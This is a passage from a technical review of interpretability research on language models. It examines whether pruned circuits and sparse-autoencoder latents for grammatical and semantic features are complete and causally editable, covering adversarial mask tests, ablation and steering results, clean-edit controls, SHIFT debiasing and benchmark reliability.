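| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents give "her" a higher probability than the original model does, which is a warning sign. The search rewards a high probability for "her", and removing anything that favours another word raises that probability. The full model contains pathways that predict other words, and Braun and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents can't suppress them. A set they learned with random masks alone had 14 subcomponents, and the probability it gave "her" also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

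The six subcomponents are part of the real mechanism, but not all of it. They correspond almost exactly to the most influential subcomponents in the two main pathways of the larger set. In the full model, ablating one of the six, which writes the female information at "lost", changed the top prediction to "his".

The larger set isn't complete either, since adversarial masks reduce its probability to 0.443. Some of the difference in size probably comes from the penalty on the importances, which had a weight of 1.0 in the search that found six subcomponents and only 0.09 in the one that found 150. And because the test uses a single sentence, the adversarial masks may be exploiting random noise rather than a fault that recurs across texts. But four optimisation steps were enough to break the smaller set, and the larger one survived the same attack much better.

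The matching sentence about a prince gave similar results. The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512 after "The prince lost". Plain masking again left six subcomponents, and the stricter search left 160. Of the 150 for "princess", 95 are also among the 160 for "prince" at the same positions, but the ones that carry the female information are not.

The four subcomponents on the path from "prince" are less specific to gender, since they are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Braun and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only the six subcomponents from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They suggest that male pronouns are the default unless something indicates otherwise. Similarly, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that models treat singular nouns as the default. If male pronouns are the default, "female" has subcomponents that are sharply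 relevant or irrelevant, but there may be none like them for a mask to select for "male".

### Doubts about pruned circuits

A second case makes it less likely that the weaker penalty explains most of the difference in size. Given `< u , v`, the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Plain masking with a penalty weight of 0.1 left 14 subcomponents, and the stricter search with a weight of 0.05 left 158. These weights are much closer than in the princess case. A stricter search for the same bracket straight after `u` used a weight of 0.1 and left 162.

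The bracket case can also be checked without an adversary. When Braun and colleagues removed the output subcomponents of the second attention layer at `v` from the full model, the probability of the bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needs them. When they removed the same subcomponents from the set of 158, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1 with the importances as masks. From plain masking, one would therefore wrongly conclude that these subcomponents don't matter.

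Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits with learned masks. Their criticism would also apply to the circuits in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, which came from a learned mask too, unless those circuits pass an adversarial test. For example, some of the connections left out of the circuit for closing quotation marks might help with that task in ways the pruning hid.

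There is more reason to trust the quotation-mark circuit than the six pronoun subcomponents, because researchers can follow every step of it and an edit to it had the expected effect in a dense model. These checks show that the circuit's parts matter, but parts outside it might matter too. Researchers could test this by keeping the 12 nodes fixed and letting an adversary choose how much of each remaining node to restore.

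The number of components a mask selects is therefore unreliable evidence about the grammar hypothesis unless it comes with such a test. A count of six subcomponents would make the choice of "her" look like a clean example of isolated grammar, while a count of 150 suggests that it draws on much of the model. Both cases involve grammar or punctuation, so they don't show whether plain masks would shrink the circuit for a topic by as much.

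## Does changing a component change the linguistic feature it stands for?

Researchers change the value of one or a few components to alter a linguistic feature in the output, for example to make a text more polite. These edits usually move the output in the expected direction, but often only slightly. Changing a component that detects a feature almost perfectly can have very little effect on that feature in the output. When a feature involves hundreds of components, changing them all together can still alter it clearly.

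### The edit as a formula

To edit latent *i*, one adds its direction to the model's activation, multiplied by the difference between the latent's new value and its old one:

$$x' = x + \big(z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}}\big)\,d_i$$

Ablation sets a latent's value to zero, which subtracts exactly what the latent was adding to the activation. If the activation is (4, 3) and a latent with direction (1, 0) has a value of 2, ablation gives (2, 3), and enhancement that raises the value to 10 gives (12, 3). Ablation changes nothing on tokens where the latent is already off, whereas enhancement can act on any token.

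This formula leaves the rest of the activation alone, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction would remove that part as well:

$$\hat{x}' = x + \big(z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}}\big)\,d_i - (x-\hat{x})$$

If the SAE reconstructs (4, 3) as (3.5, 2), ablating the latent inside the reconstruction gives (1.5, 2) instead of (2, 3). Some of the change in the output would then come from the reconstruction error rather than the latent. This error can be large, as it was in the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) therefore keep the error term in place when they edit. Jing and colleagues compare the edited output with that of the unedited SAE model, so any error should affect both outputs.

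### Editing five linguistic features

Jing and colleagues report edits of five linguistic features in Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they took the three latents with the best detection scores, set each one to 10 or to 0 while the model generated text, and averaged the results. People could not easily see the effect of changing a single latent, so they had GPT-4o compare the first 100 tokens of the edited and unedited texts and choose the one in which the feature was more prominent, based on its frequency, accuracy and fit with the context.

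The table gives the share of edits that moved the feature in the intended direction, with the share for random latents from the same layer in brackets:

| Linguistic feature | Layer | Enhancement | Ablation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) | 8.3 |
| Linking verbs | 18 | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) | 22.9 |
| Causality | 22 | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) | 12.0 |
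| Simile | 26 | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 31 | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) | 46.9 |

These results are much weaker when compared with edits to random latents. Ablating the past-tense latents counted as a success 48% of the time, but so did ablating random latents 44% of the time. If each rate comes from 50 texts, a difference of less than about 19 percentage points could easily be chance. By that standard, linking verbs and simile respond to enhancement, politeness responds to both ablation and enhancement, and past tense and causality respond to neither. Jing and colleagues conclude that all the features show clear causal effects, which overstates the results.

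The combined score is a harmonic mean of the two effects after a correction for the random latents. If *T* is the success rate for the chosen latents and *R* the rate for random ones, the corrected effects are:

$$E_{\text{enh}} = \frac{T-R}{1-R}, \qquad E_{\text{abl}} = \frac{T-R}{T}$$

For politeness these are 0.41 and 0.55, and their harmonic mean is 0.469, or 46.9 out of 100. The score has an odd rule for edits that do worse than random ones. It drops the minus sign and halves the effect, so the failed ablation of simile still counts slightly in simile's favour. (With the rates in the table, the formula gives 7.6 for simile, not the published 6.9.)

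The most successful edit changed politeness, which is a pragmatic feature rather than a grammatical one. But the comparison has at least two confounds. Layer 31 is the model's last layer, so no later layer can counteract an edit there. The edits also differed in relative strength, although the new value was always 10. The English morphological latents had an average maximum activation of 0.35 at layer 8, while the pragmatic ones reached 2.03 at layer 30, so 10 is about 29 times the usual maximum for the first group and about 5 times for the second. Enhancing the past-tense latent made the text incoherent, and a judge that considers accuracy and context would probably give such text a lower score.

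An ablation can also only suppress a feature that the unedited output contains. In one example, the prompt was a request for a story about the model itself, and the unedited output was "I'm not a story, I'm a bot," which has no past-tense verb to suppress. In the politeness example, the unedited output did contain polite wording. It was "May I have your phone number?" before the ablation and "OK, what is your name?" after it.

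The simile latent may represent figurative or vivid language in general, rather than simile alone. When Jing and colleagues enhanced it and asked for a sentence about winter, the model wrote "It's an icy haze." They count this as a simile, but strictly it is a metaphor. They also found the text less vivid after ablating the latent.

Changing several latents at once helped little. The researchers edited up to four simile or politeness latents together at layer 26, with 200 enhancements and 200 ablations per feature. With more latents, enhancement succeeded less often and ablation more often. But the same happened with random latents, and the gap between chosen and random latents hardly changed. Editing more latents seems mainly to have made the text worse, which makes any linguistic feature less prominent.

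### Ablating single-token latents

Latents that stand for a single token allow a more exact test than a judge's noisy opinion of a whole text, because one can measure how much ablating a latent changes the logit of its token. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* on latents whose direction resembles the embedding of one token much more than that of any other. They ablated each latent on 4,096 passages and compared the result with the ablation of random latents that had similar activations.

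The SAEs came from GemmaScope and LlamaScope, two public collections for Gemma and Llama models, and from a set of BatchTopK SAEs. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating the single-token latents lowered the logit of their token significantly more than ablating the random ones did:

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Latents whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
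| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

For the last column, Cho and colleagues converted the activation at the edited layer directly into token scores, as if it came from the model's final layer. They counted a token as keeping its rank if, after the edit, it was no more than about twice as far down the list of scores as before. With the LlamaScope SAEs, nearly every token kept its rank. So an effect can be statistically significant in almost every layer but too small to matter much.

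The two Gemma 3 1B rows show that the choice of SAE affects the result even when the language model stays the same. The activation function doesn't explain this. Across 627 pairs of latents for the same tokens, the BatchTopK latents had larger effects than the GemmaScope latents, which use JumpReLU. But when SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B differed only in their activation function, JumpReLU latents had larger effects than TopK ones. Other parts of the training, such as the data or the number of latents, may be responsible. The small effects for LlamaScope are harder to interpret because those SAEs belong to different language models, which could be the cause.

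Ablating a component affects the output more in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, ablation lowered the token's logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. But ablations in early layers disrupted more of what the later layers computed than late ablations did, by a factor of 4 to 16 in the Gemma models.

The word classes also differ, in a way that partly supports the grammar hypothesis. A drop in the logit multiplies a token's odds relative to any other token, and the last column converts the average drop into that factor:

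| Type of token | Average change in logit | Latents with a change above 0.1 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.522 | 58% | 0.59 |
| Function words | −0.220 | 38% | 0.80 |
| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 13% | 0.93 |
| Nouns with ordinary content | −0.063 | 13% | 0.94 |
| Abbreviations | −0.033 | 9% | 0.97 |

On average, latents for function words affect the output more than latents for nouns, but most function-word latents still change the logit by less than 0.1. The averages also pool six models, so some of the difference could come from which models or layers contain each class of latent. A latent for a single noun also differs from a latent for a topic.

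Cho and colleagues' measure probably misses some effects, because it records the logit of the latent's own token at the positions where the latent is active. If the latent is active on the token itself, this is the logit for the same token coming next. When Cunningham and colleagues switched off an apostrophe latent, the prediction that fell most was "s", not another apostrophe. A latent could have a strong effect of that kind and still score near zero on this measure.

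In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found much larger effects under more favourable conditions. They selected latents that promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "your" and its equivalents in several languages. They ablated 100 per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the text that activated it most strongly. Depending on the layer, the logit of the token most associated with the latent changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents active at the same position. A latent can therefore have a strong effect where it is most active but a weak one on average. Only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models passed the selection, so the result doesn't apply to latents in general.

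Liu and Deng also distinguish between the input that activates a latent and the output it promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early latents have encoder templates that match particular input tokens, but their decoder directions promote no particular output token. In late layers the pattern reverses. An early latent can therefore detect a word very well without making that word more likely in the output.

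### Why detection doesn't predict the effect of an edit

Researchers usually look for latents that are active when a linguistic feature is present, then edit them and expect the feature to change. Guo and colleagues explain mathematically why this can fail. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal on natural text, but the model's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Natural text can't reveal this because the two coordinates never differ there.

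A latent for quotation marks and a latent for reported speech could look equally good in a detection test if they are nearly always active together, even if the model uses only the reported-speech latent to predict a closing quotation mark.

To measure the effect of an edit, Guo and colleagues use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output *F* changes as the activation *H* moves in each direction. For an edit Δ, the estimated effect is

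$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

They compare this with ρ, the effect one would predict from a straight line fitted to the latent's score and the output across many prompts. The difference between the two has three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

- The term *s* comes from curvature. A line fitted across different prompts can have a different slope from the model's response to a small change on any one of them.
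- The term *c* comes from activations that change together in natural text, although the edit changes only some of them.
- The term *e* arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together. An ablation is largest where the latent is most active, and the model may be unusually sensitive or insensitive there. The term is zero when the edit is the same on every prompt.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models, with tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. For latents selected by an association test, the median effect of steering (adding a fixed multiple of the latent's direction) was only 2.8% to 4.6% of what the fitted line predicted. For ablations that had some effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly 91% to 97% of the time, and the fitted line 17% to 35%. The line does worse than chance partly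 because it uses only the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicts no effect for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens, and that prediction counts as wrong.

Ablating the latent most strongly associated with a feature can change the output less than ablating a lower-ranked one. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent with the strongest association barely changed this, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter of the size. This example was chosen after the results were seen, but the pattern also held across 28 comparisons of candidate latents. The gradient identified the latent with the largest steering effect 16 times, the association test 3 times and the fitted line once.

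The gradient is reliable only for edits of moderate size. It predicted effects well when the researchers steered by about a latent's highest natural activation, but at five times that strength, most effects differed from the estimate by more than half. Jing and colleagues set latents to about that level or well above it, so a gradient might not have predicted their results. None of the tasks tests a grammatical feature directly, although the mathematical argument applies to any latent.

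### Compensation by other components

Ablation may also fail because other components do the same job. Jing and colleagues suggest this as the reason why their ablations were weaker than their enhancements. Whether it leads to that pattern depends on how the components combine. Suppose that three latents represent the same linguistic feature:

| How the model uses the three latents | Ablate one when all are active | Enhance one when all are inactive |
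|---|---|---|
| Any one of them is enough | No change | The feature appears |
| It needs all three | The feature disappears | No change |

The results for simile and linking verbs fit the first row. Solinsky and Pakhomov's results for plurals in Pythia-70M fit the second row, because the plural was much easier to remove than to add. So compensation isn't a general rule, even for grammar.

Ablating all four latents together did not have a much larger effect than ablating random latents. This is evidence against the simplest form of compensation, in which the other three latents in the layer make up for the missing one. Latents that the search missed or latents in other layers could still be compensating, or the four latents may have little effect.

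Cho and colleagues measure a token's rank at the edited layer, before any later layer can respond to the edit. A token that keeps its rank there does so because the rest of the activation already contained enough information about it, or because the latent contributed little. They describe these tokens as "recovered", which makes it easy to confuse redundancy with an active response to the edit.

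Bracket closing in the four-layer model of Braun and colleagues gives a clearer picture, because they ablated two components both separately and together. The two MLP subcomponents with the largest direct contributions to the prediction of `>` after `< u , v` are in the last two layers:

| Ablated from the full model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The subcomponent in the fourth layer | 0.158 |
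| The subcomponent in the third layer | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

These are large effects for single subcomponents, and there is little sign that either one compensates for the other. The first ablation multiplies the odds of `>` by 0.16 and the second by 0.27. If the effects were independent, the two ablations together would lower the probability to about 0.048, which is almost exactly the measured value. If each subcomponent could take over from the other, ablating both would have lowered the probability far more.

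The lost probability went largely to other delimiters, such as `)` and a comma. Braun and colleagues infer that the model still had the information that a bracket was open, but no longer which type it was. A second ablation, which removed the output subcomponents of the third attention layer at `v`, supports this more directly. The probability of `>` fell to 0.02, while that of `)` rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of `]` from 0.015 to 0.075.

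Whether the edit worked depends on the definition of the linguistic feature. The two subcomponents have a strong and fairly specific effect on closing angle brackets, but if the feature is closing brackets in general, ablating them changes which bracket the model predicts and leaves much of the feature intact. Similarly, when an ablation in the same model replaced "her" with "his", the model still predicted a possessive pronoun. In both cases, other components supply a more general version of the removed feature.

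### Are isolated features easier to edit?

Isolating a feature in a latent does not necessarily make the feature easy to edit. Jing and colleagues found a past-tense latent that made no errors in their detection test, but past tense has the second-lowest combined score for editing. Simile and politeness have the same number of latents at layer 26, but simile has the lowest score and politeness the highest.

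Averages over whole domains give more support to the idea that features with higher detection scores also have higher editing scores. Syntax and pragmatics have the highest average detection scores in English, and the highest editing scores are for linking verbs, a syntactic feature, and politeness, a pragmatic one. But the detection averages only range from 0.75 to 0.82, and three of the four domains have just one edited feature. This is too little evidence to establish a relationship, especially since the edits were in different layers.

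A spread feature can also be editable. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied narrativity, the degree to which a text is like a story. They scored texts from 1 to 5 for how much they involve characters, a sequence of events and a world the reader can imagine. They then selected every SAE latent whose activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the score, and ablated the whole set on 394 texts that they had not used for the selection:

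| Model | Latents ablated | Correlation of damage with narrativity | Same, for random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 695 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,529 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,211 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

"Damage" is the increase in the model's prediction loss, so the ablation worsened prediction more on story-like texts than on other texts. It also made the texts that Gemma and Llama wrote less story-like than random ablations of the same size did. The selected latents are less than 1% of each model's latents, but there are far too many of them to call any one a dedicated component.

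Liu and colleagues ablated the latents only in groups, so a much smaller number might have been enough. The random sets matched the selected ones in size but not in how often their latents were active. Still, the experiment shows that one can edit a broad property of a text without finding a single latent for it. When they ablated the latents for characters, events and the imagined world separately, they found some specific effects for characters and events but none for the imagined world, so the parts of narrativity were harder to edit separately than the whole.

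A latent's layer seems to predict its direct effect on the output better than how well the latent isolates a feature. In the Gemma models, ablating single-token latents tended to have a larger effect in deeper layers (correlations of 0.61 to 0.97), although all these latents isolate their features about equally well. Differences in layer could also explain much of politeness's lead over the past tense. To separate the effects of layer and isolation, researchers would need to edit latents for both features in the same layer and at the same multiple of their natural activations.

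## What else changes when a component is edited?

It isn't enough to know that an edit changed its target, because it may have changed other things too. An edit that makes a verb plural may also change the next noun or the tense, or make the model worse at writing English. Replacing one sentence's whole activation with another's would change almost any linguistic feature, along with most other things.

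Edits of grammatical number can be quite clean, although in some models they rarely work. There is less evidence on edits of semantic features, and it is harder to compare. Fine-tuning does at least as well as editing components when there are enough labelled examples.

### Two measurements

An edit is clean if the target changes and matched controls don't. Suppose an edit aims to make a model prefer "are" to "is" after "The author near the lamp". It takes new latent values from "The authors near the lamp", which should switch the verb. The control edits the same latents at the same strength but takes the values from "The author near the lamps", so the model should still prefer "is".

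If $T_i$ is 1 when the edit switches the verb in sentence *i*, and $C_i$ is 1 when the control leaves it alone, the share of clean edits is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,C_i$$

Changes to the target and the control have to be scored together for each sentence. If the target changes in 80% of sentences and the control stays the same in 70%, the share of clean edits, where both happen, could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. An edit that does nothing passes every control, so a perfect control score means little by itself.

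A control like this checks for only one side effect. A broader control compares all the model's predictions before and after the edit, on text where the target is absent. Jing and colleagues used random latents to test whether an effect depends on the choice of latents, not to measure what else the edit changes.

### Sentences with two names

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compared SAEs with feature dictionaries they built from labels. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the correct next name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

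The supervised feature for one value of an attribute is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Changing the answer from Mary to Anna means subtracting $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and adding $u_{\text{Anna}}$. If $u_{\text{Mary}}$ is (2, 0) and $u_{\text{Anna}}$ is (0, 3), an activation of (3, 2) becomes (1, 5).

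The researchers put both kinds of dictionary through three tests:

- **Approximation.** They replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and check that the model still picks the right name. They also remove the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the error, and check that the ability disappears.
- **Control.** They change one attribute and compare the model's next token with the one it predicts when they insert the real activation from a sentence with that attribute changed. The share of matches is the edit accuracy.
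- **Interpretation.** They compute an F1 score for how well each latent matches a set of sentences, such as those whose answer is Mary.

An SAE may have no single latent for Mary, so the control test allowed each edit to remove or add up to two latents. A greedy search chose them to bring the activation as close as possible to the intended one. In a stricter version, the researchers chose the latents by their F1 scores.

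They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. If latent *i* has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, its share of the reconstruction is

$$w_i = \frac{(f_i d_i)^{\top}(\hat{a}-b)}{\lVert \hat{a}-b\rVert^2}$$

where *b* is the decoder's bias. These shares add up to 1. The measure guards against an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order. Such an SAE could change the answer by swapping a single latent, but the swap would replace everything else as well. If the three attributes contribute equally, a clean edit removes a third of the reconstruction, while this one removes all of it.

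Standard ReLU SAEs trained on the task's own sentences approximated the activations well but were much worse than the supervised dictionaries at control. Allowing more than two latents helped only slightly. Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionaries, especially when the search could use any latents. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text approximated the activations poorly and were the worst at control, even though many of their latents had F1 scores above 0.8.

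The good results came under favourable conditions. The TopK SAE had exactly three active latents, one for each attribute, and was trained on the same templated sentences. SAEs trained on general text, which researchers normally use, were the weakest here, although the ones Makelov and colleagues tested for control used the older ReLU design. They also noticed that their SAEs tended to split one concept into many latents, which would make an edit with only two latents harder.

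### Agreement edits with a control

Delisle and Tan used the control with the plural distractor on 32,000 prompts, built from ten templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 distractor nouns, with each noun in the singular and the plural. Every prompt has a donor, in which the subject's number changes, so the verb has to change too, and a control, in which only the distractor's number changes. They chose latents using one set of templates and words and tested with a separate set.

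From the 50 latents that did most damage when ablated, they picked the five that moved the verb most. Since the top 50 in several models mostly reconstruct one dominant direction, they also tried leaving out the latents aligned with it, and training a new SAE with the direction removed. The table gives the percentage of clean edits:

| Model | Original top 50 | Aligned latents left out | New SAE | Aligned latents left out, double strength |
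|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 49.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 78.7 |

Random latents never succeeded at normal strength. With every set of latents, the control left the verb unchanged in at least 98% of prompts. Nearly all the failures at normal strength therefore occurred because the edit was too weak to switch the verb, not because the latents also responded to the distractor. Doubling the change gave far more clean edits in every model where the edit worked at all, but it pushed the latents beyond the donor's values. At half strength, almost no edit succeeded.

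Editing one latent succeeded nearly as often as editing five (64.5% versus 64.8% in Gemma, and 31.8% versus 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B). This is some of the best evidence that grammatical number can have a dedicated component, because a single latent switched the verb in most of Gemma's test sentences and did not respond to the other noun. But the control measures only the choice between "is" and "are", so the edit could have changed other predictions without affecting the score.

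### Verbs and names under the same edit

Delisle and Tan also applied one method to both agreement and the task with two names. They made the edits inside the SAE's reconstruction and chose five latents by their success rate on a selection set. These are the percentages of clean edits with the aligned latents left out:

| Model | Agreement | Names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.3 | 12.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 15.6 | 1.2 |
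| Pythia-1.4B | 67.0 | 0.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.3 | 2.4 |

Agreement was easier to edit in seven of the eight models, usually by a wide margin. But the test design favoured agreement, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems for the hypothesis that grammar is isolated and meaning is spread out. Number has only two values, so a latent for the plural can help with every noun. There are many names, and the test sentences used different words from the selection sentences, so a latent for one name would probably not have helped in the test. Makelov and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing latents separately for each edit.

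A name is also a poor substitute for a topic like medicine. A closer comparison would be to edit two-valued semantic features, such as whether a text is about medicine or law, using the same search and the same kind of control.

### Gender cues in a profession classifier

Some edits are meant to remove a feature without replacing it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, as it would if every professor were a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier had no way to learn which of the two it was supposed to predict.

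Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's output, and keep the ones with the largest effects.
2. Have a person look at these latents and mark those that are irrelevant to the profession.
3. Ablate the marked latents.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on what is left.

The researchers then tested the classifier on balanced data, in which gender and profession are unrelated. The gender column gives the accuracy of the classifier's answers as guesses of the person's gender, so it should be close to 50. The last column gives the accuracy on whichever group does worst among male and female professors and nurses:

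| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After ablation | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

This edit is fairly clean by both measurements. The classifier nearly stopped using gender, and after retraining it predicted professions as well as one trained on balanced data, so the ablation evidently removed little that the profession task needs. Ablating neurons instead of latents worked much worse, with an accuracy of 75.5% for profession and 73.2% for gender.

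Better SAEs can improve the result. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAE with a specialised one meant to capture rare concepts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5%, while overall accuracy for profession rose only from 88.5% to 90.2%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found the relevant latents with a different method and matched or slightly beat SHIFT using fewer latents.

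The method removes a whole set of latents, so this doesn't show that gender has one dedicated component. The method also changes a classifier's decision, and its effect on the text that the language model writes could be different. Gender is also an awkward test of the hypothesis, because biographies reveal it through first names and other content as well as through pronouns, which are grammatical.

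Marks and colleagues also tested ablation on a purely grammatical target, subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Ablating a few latents from the circuit destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, while doing the same damage with neurons required ablating hundreds. The experiment had no matched control, so it doesn't show whether the edit was clean. The circuits for "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like" also overlapped heavily, so an edit aimed at one of these constructions would probably change the other too.

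### Automatic tests of removal

SHIFT needs a person to judge the latents, which makes it slow to repeat across many SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, automates it by ablating the *n* latents that contribute most to a probe for the unwanted feature. The resulting test, spurious correlation removal, measures how much of the gap to an unbiased classifier the ablation closes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

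The accuracies for profession that Marks and colleagues report before retraining give a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Automatic scores are usually much lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.17 with ten latents ablated and 0.35 with 500. The models and classifiers differ, so we can't tell from the gap how much the human judgement contributes.

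It is hard to control which feature the biased classifier relies on. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that the classifier relied mostly on gender in Pythia-70M, but hardly used gender in Gemma 2 2B when the training batches were large. For Pythia, the test therefore had to be reversed, removing profession to improve the prediction of gender. Without that change, a low score could mean that the classifier never depended on the feature the edit removed.

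A related test, targeted probe perturbation, matches the definition of a clean edit more closely. It trains a probe for each of several professions, ablates the latents whose removal most damages one probe, and compares that damage with the damage to the others. An ideal edit would make the probe for nurses fail without affecting the one for professors.

Chanin concludes that neither test should be used to evaluate SAEs, for three reasons:

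- **Noise.** When he scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two single scores would have to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable, which is almost as large as the score itself.
- **Training.** With 500 latents, the scores on both tests fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better.
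- **Known answers.** On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal with many latents gave lower scores to SAEs that had recovered the features better.

Small improvements on these tests therefore mean very little. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that masking tokens during training changed the perturbation score on Gemma by less than 1.6 points out of 100. By Chanin's estimates, a difference would have to be about 4 to 8 points to be reliable, depending on the number of latents.

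Chanin found another test, RAVEL, more dependable. It uses latents to change one attribute the model predicts for an entity, and checks that related entities stay the same. The main RAVEL score varied by only about 0.2% between seeds and was one of the few that could distinguish similar SAEs. The public Gemma SAE scored 0.71, so edits of semantic attributes can be at least partly selective. Running the same test on number or tense would allow a direct comparison between semantic and grammatical edits.

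### Prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who only wants more of a certain feature in the output can ask for it in the prompt or fine-tune the model on examples, without needing an SAE. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small addition to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *AxBench* (2025) compared such methods with steering by SAE latents and found that the SAEs did worse than a set of simple baselines.

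The replies mostly blame the choice of latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that its direction promotes. The input score measures how well these tokens match the ones that activate the latent, and the output score measures how well they match the latent's effect on the text the model writes. In Gemma 2 models, latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Guo and colleagues similarly found that a latent's association with a feature poorly predicted the effect of editing that latent.

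Feature splitting may be another reason. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores does not work best. Latents whose directions are close to the direction of a linear probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests also selecting a feature's split latents. For example, if an SAE has four latents for the apostrophe, editing only the top one would leave the other three unchanged.

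Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought SAEs close to LoRA's level on AxBench by using a supervised method to select and label the latents. They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right. It shows that the latents can steer well, but part of the appeal of SAEs was that they find features without labels, and anyone with labelled examples could also use them for fine-tuning. SAEs with many active latents per token also steered well in their experiments, so a good edit may not require a very sparse SAE.

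### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire edited a subcomponent of a four-layer model's weights and compared the side effects with those of LoRA. They wanted the model to continue every emoticon with "o", so that ":" or "=" would become a surprised face. Because colons have many other uses, adding "o" after every colon would have ruined ordinary text, so they needed a component that responds to how the colon is used.

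The researchers found six subcomponents that activate on the first character of emoticons, all in the third MLP layer's output matrix. These activate little or not at all elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts. The researchers chose subcomponent 2359, labeled "punctuation marks starting an emoticon".

The edit kept the direction that the subcomponent reads and replaced the one it writes, $u_c$, with a multiple of the direction that raises the score of "o":

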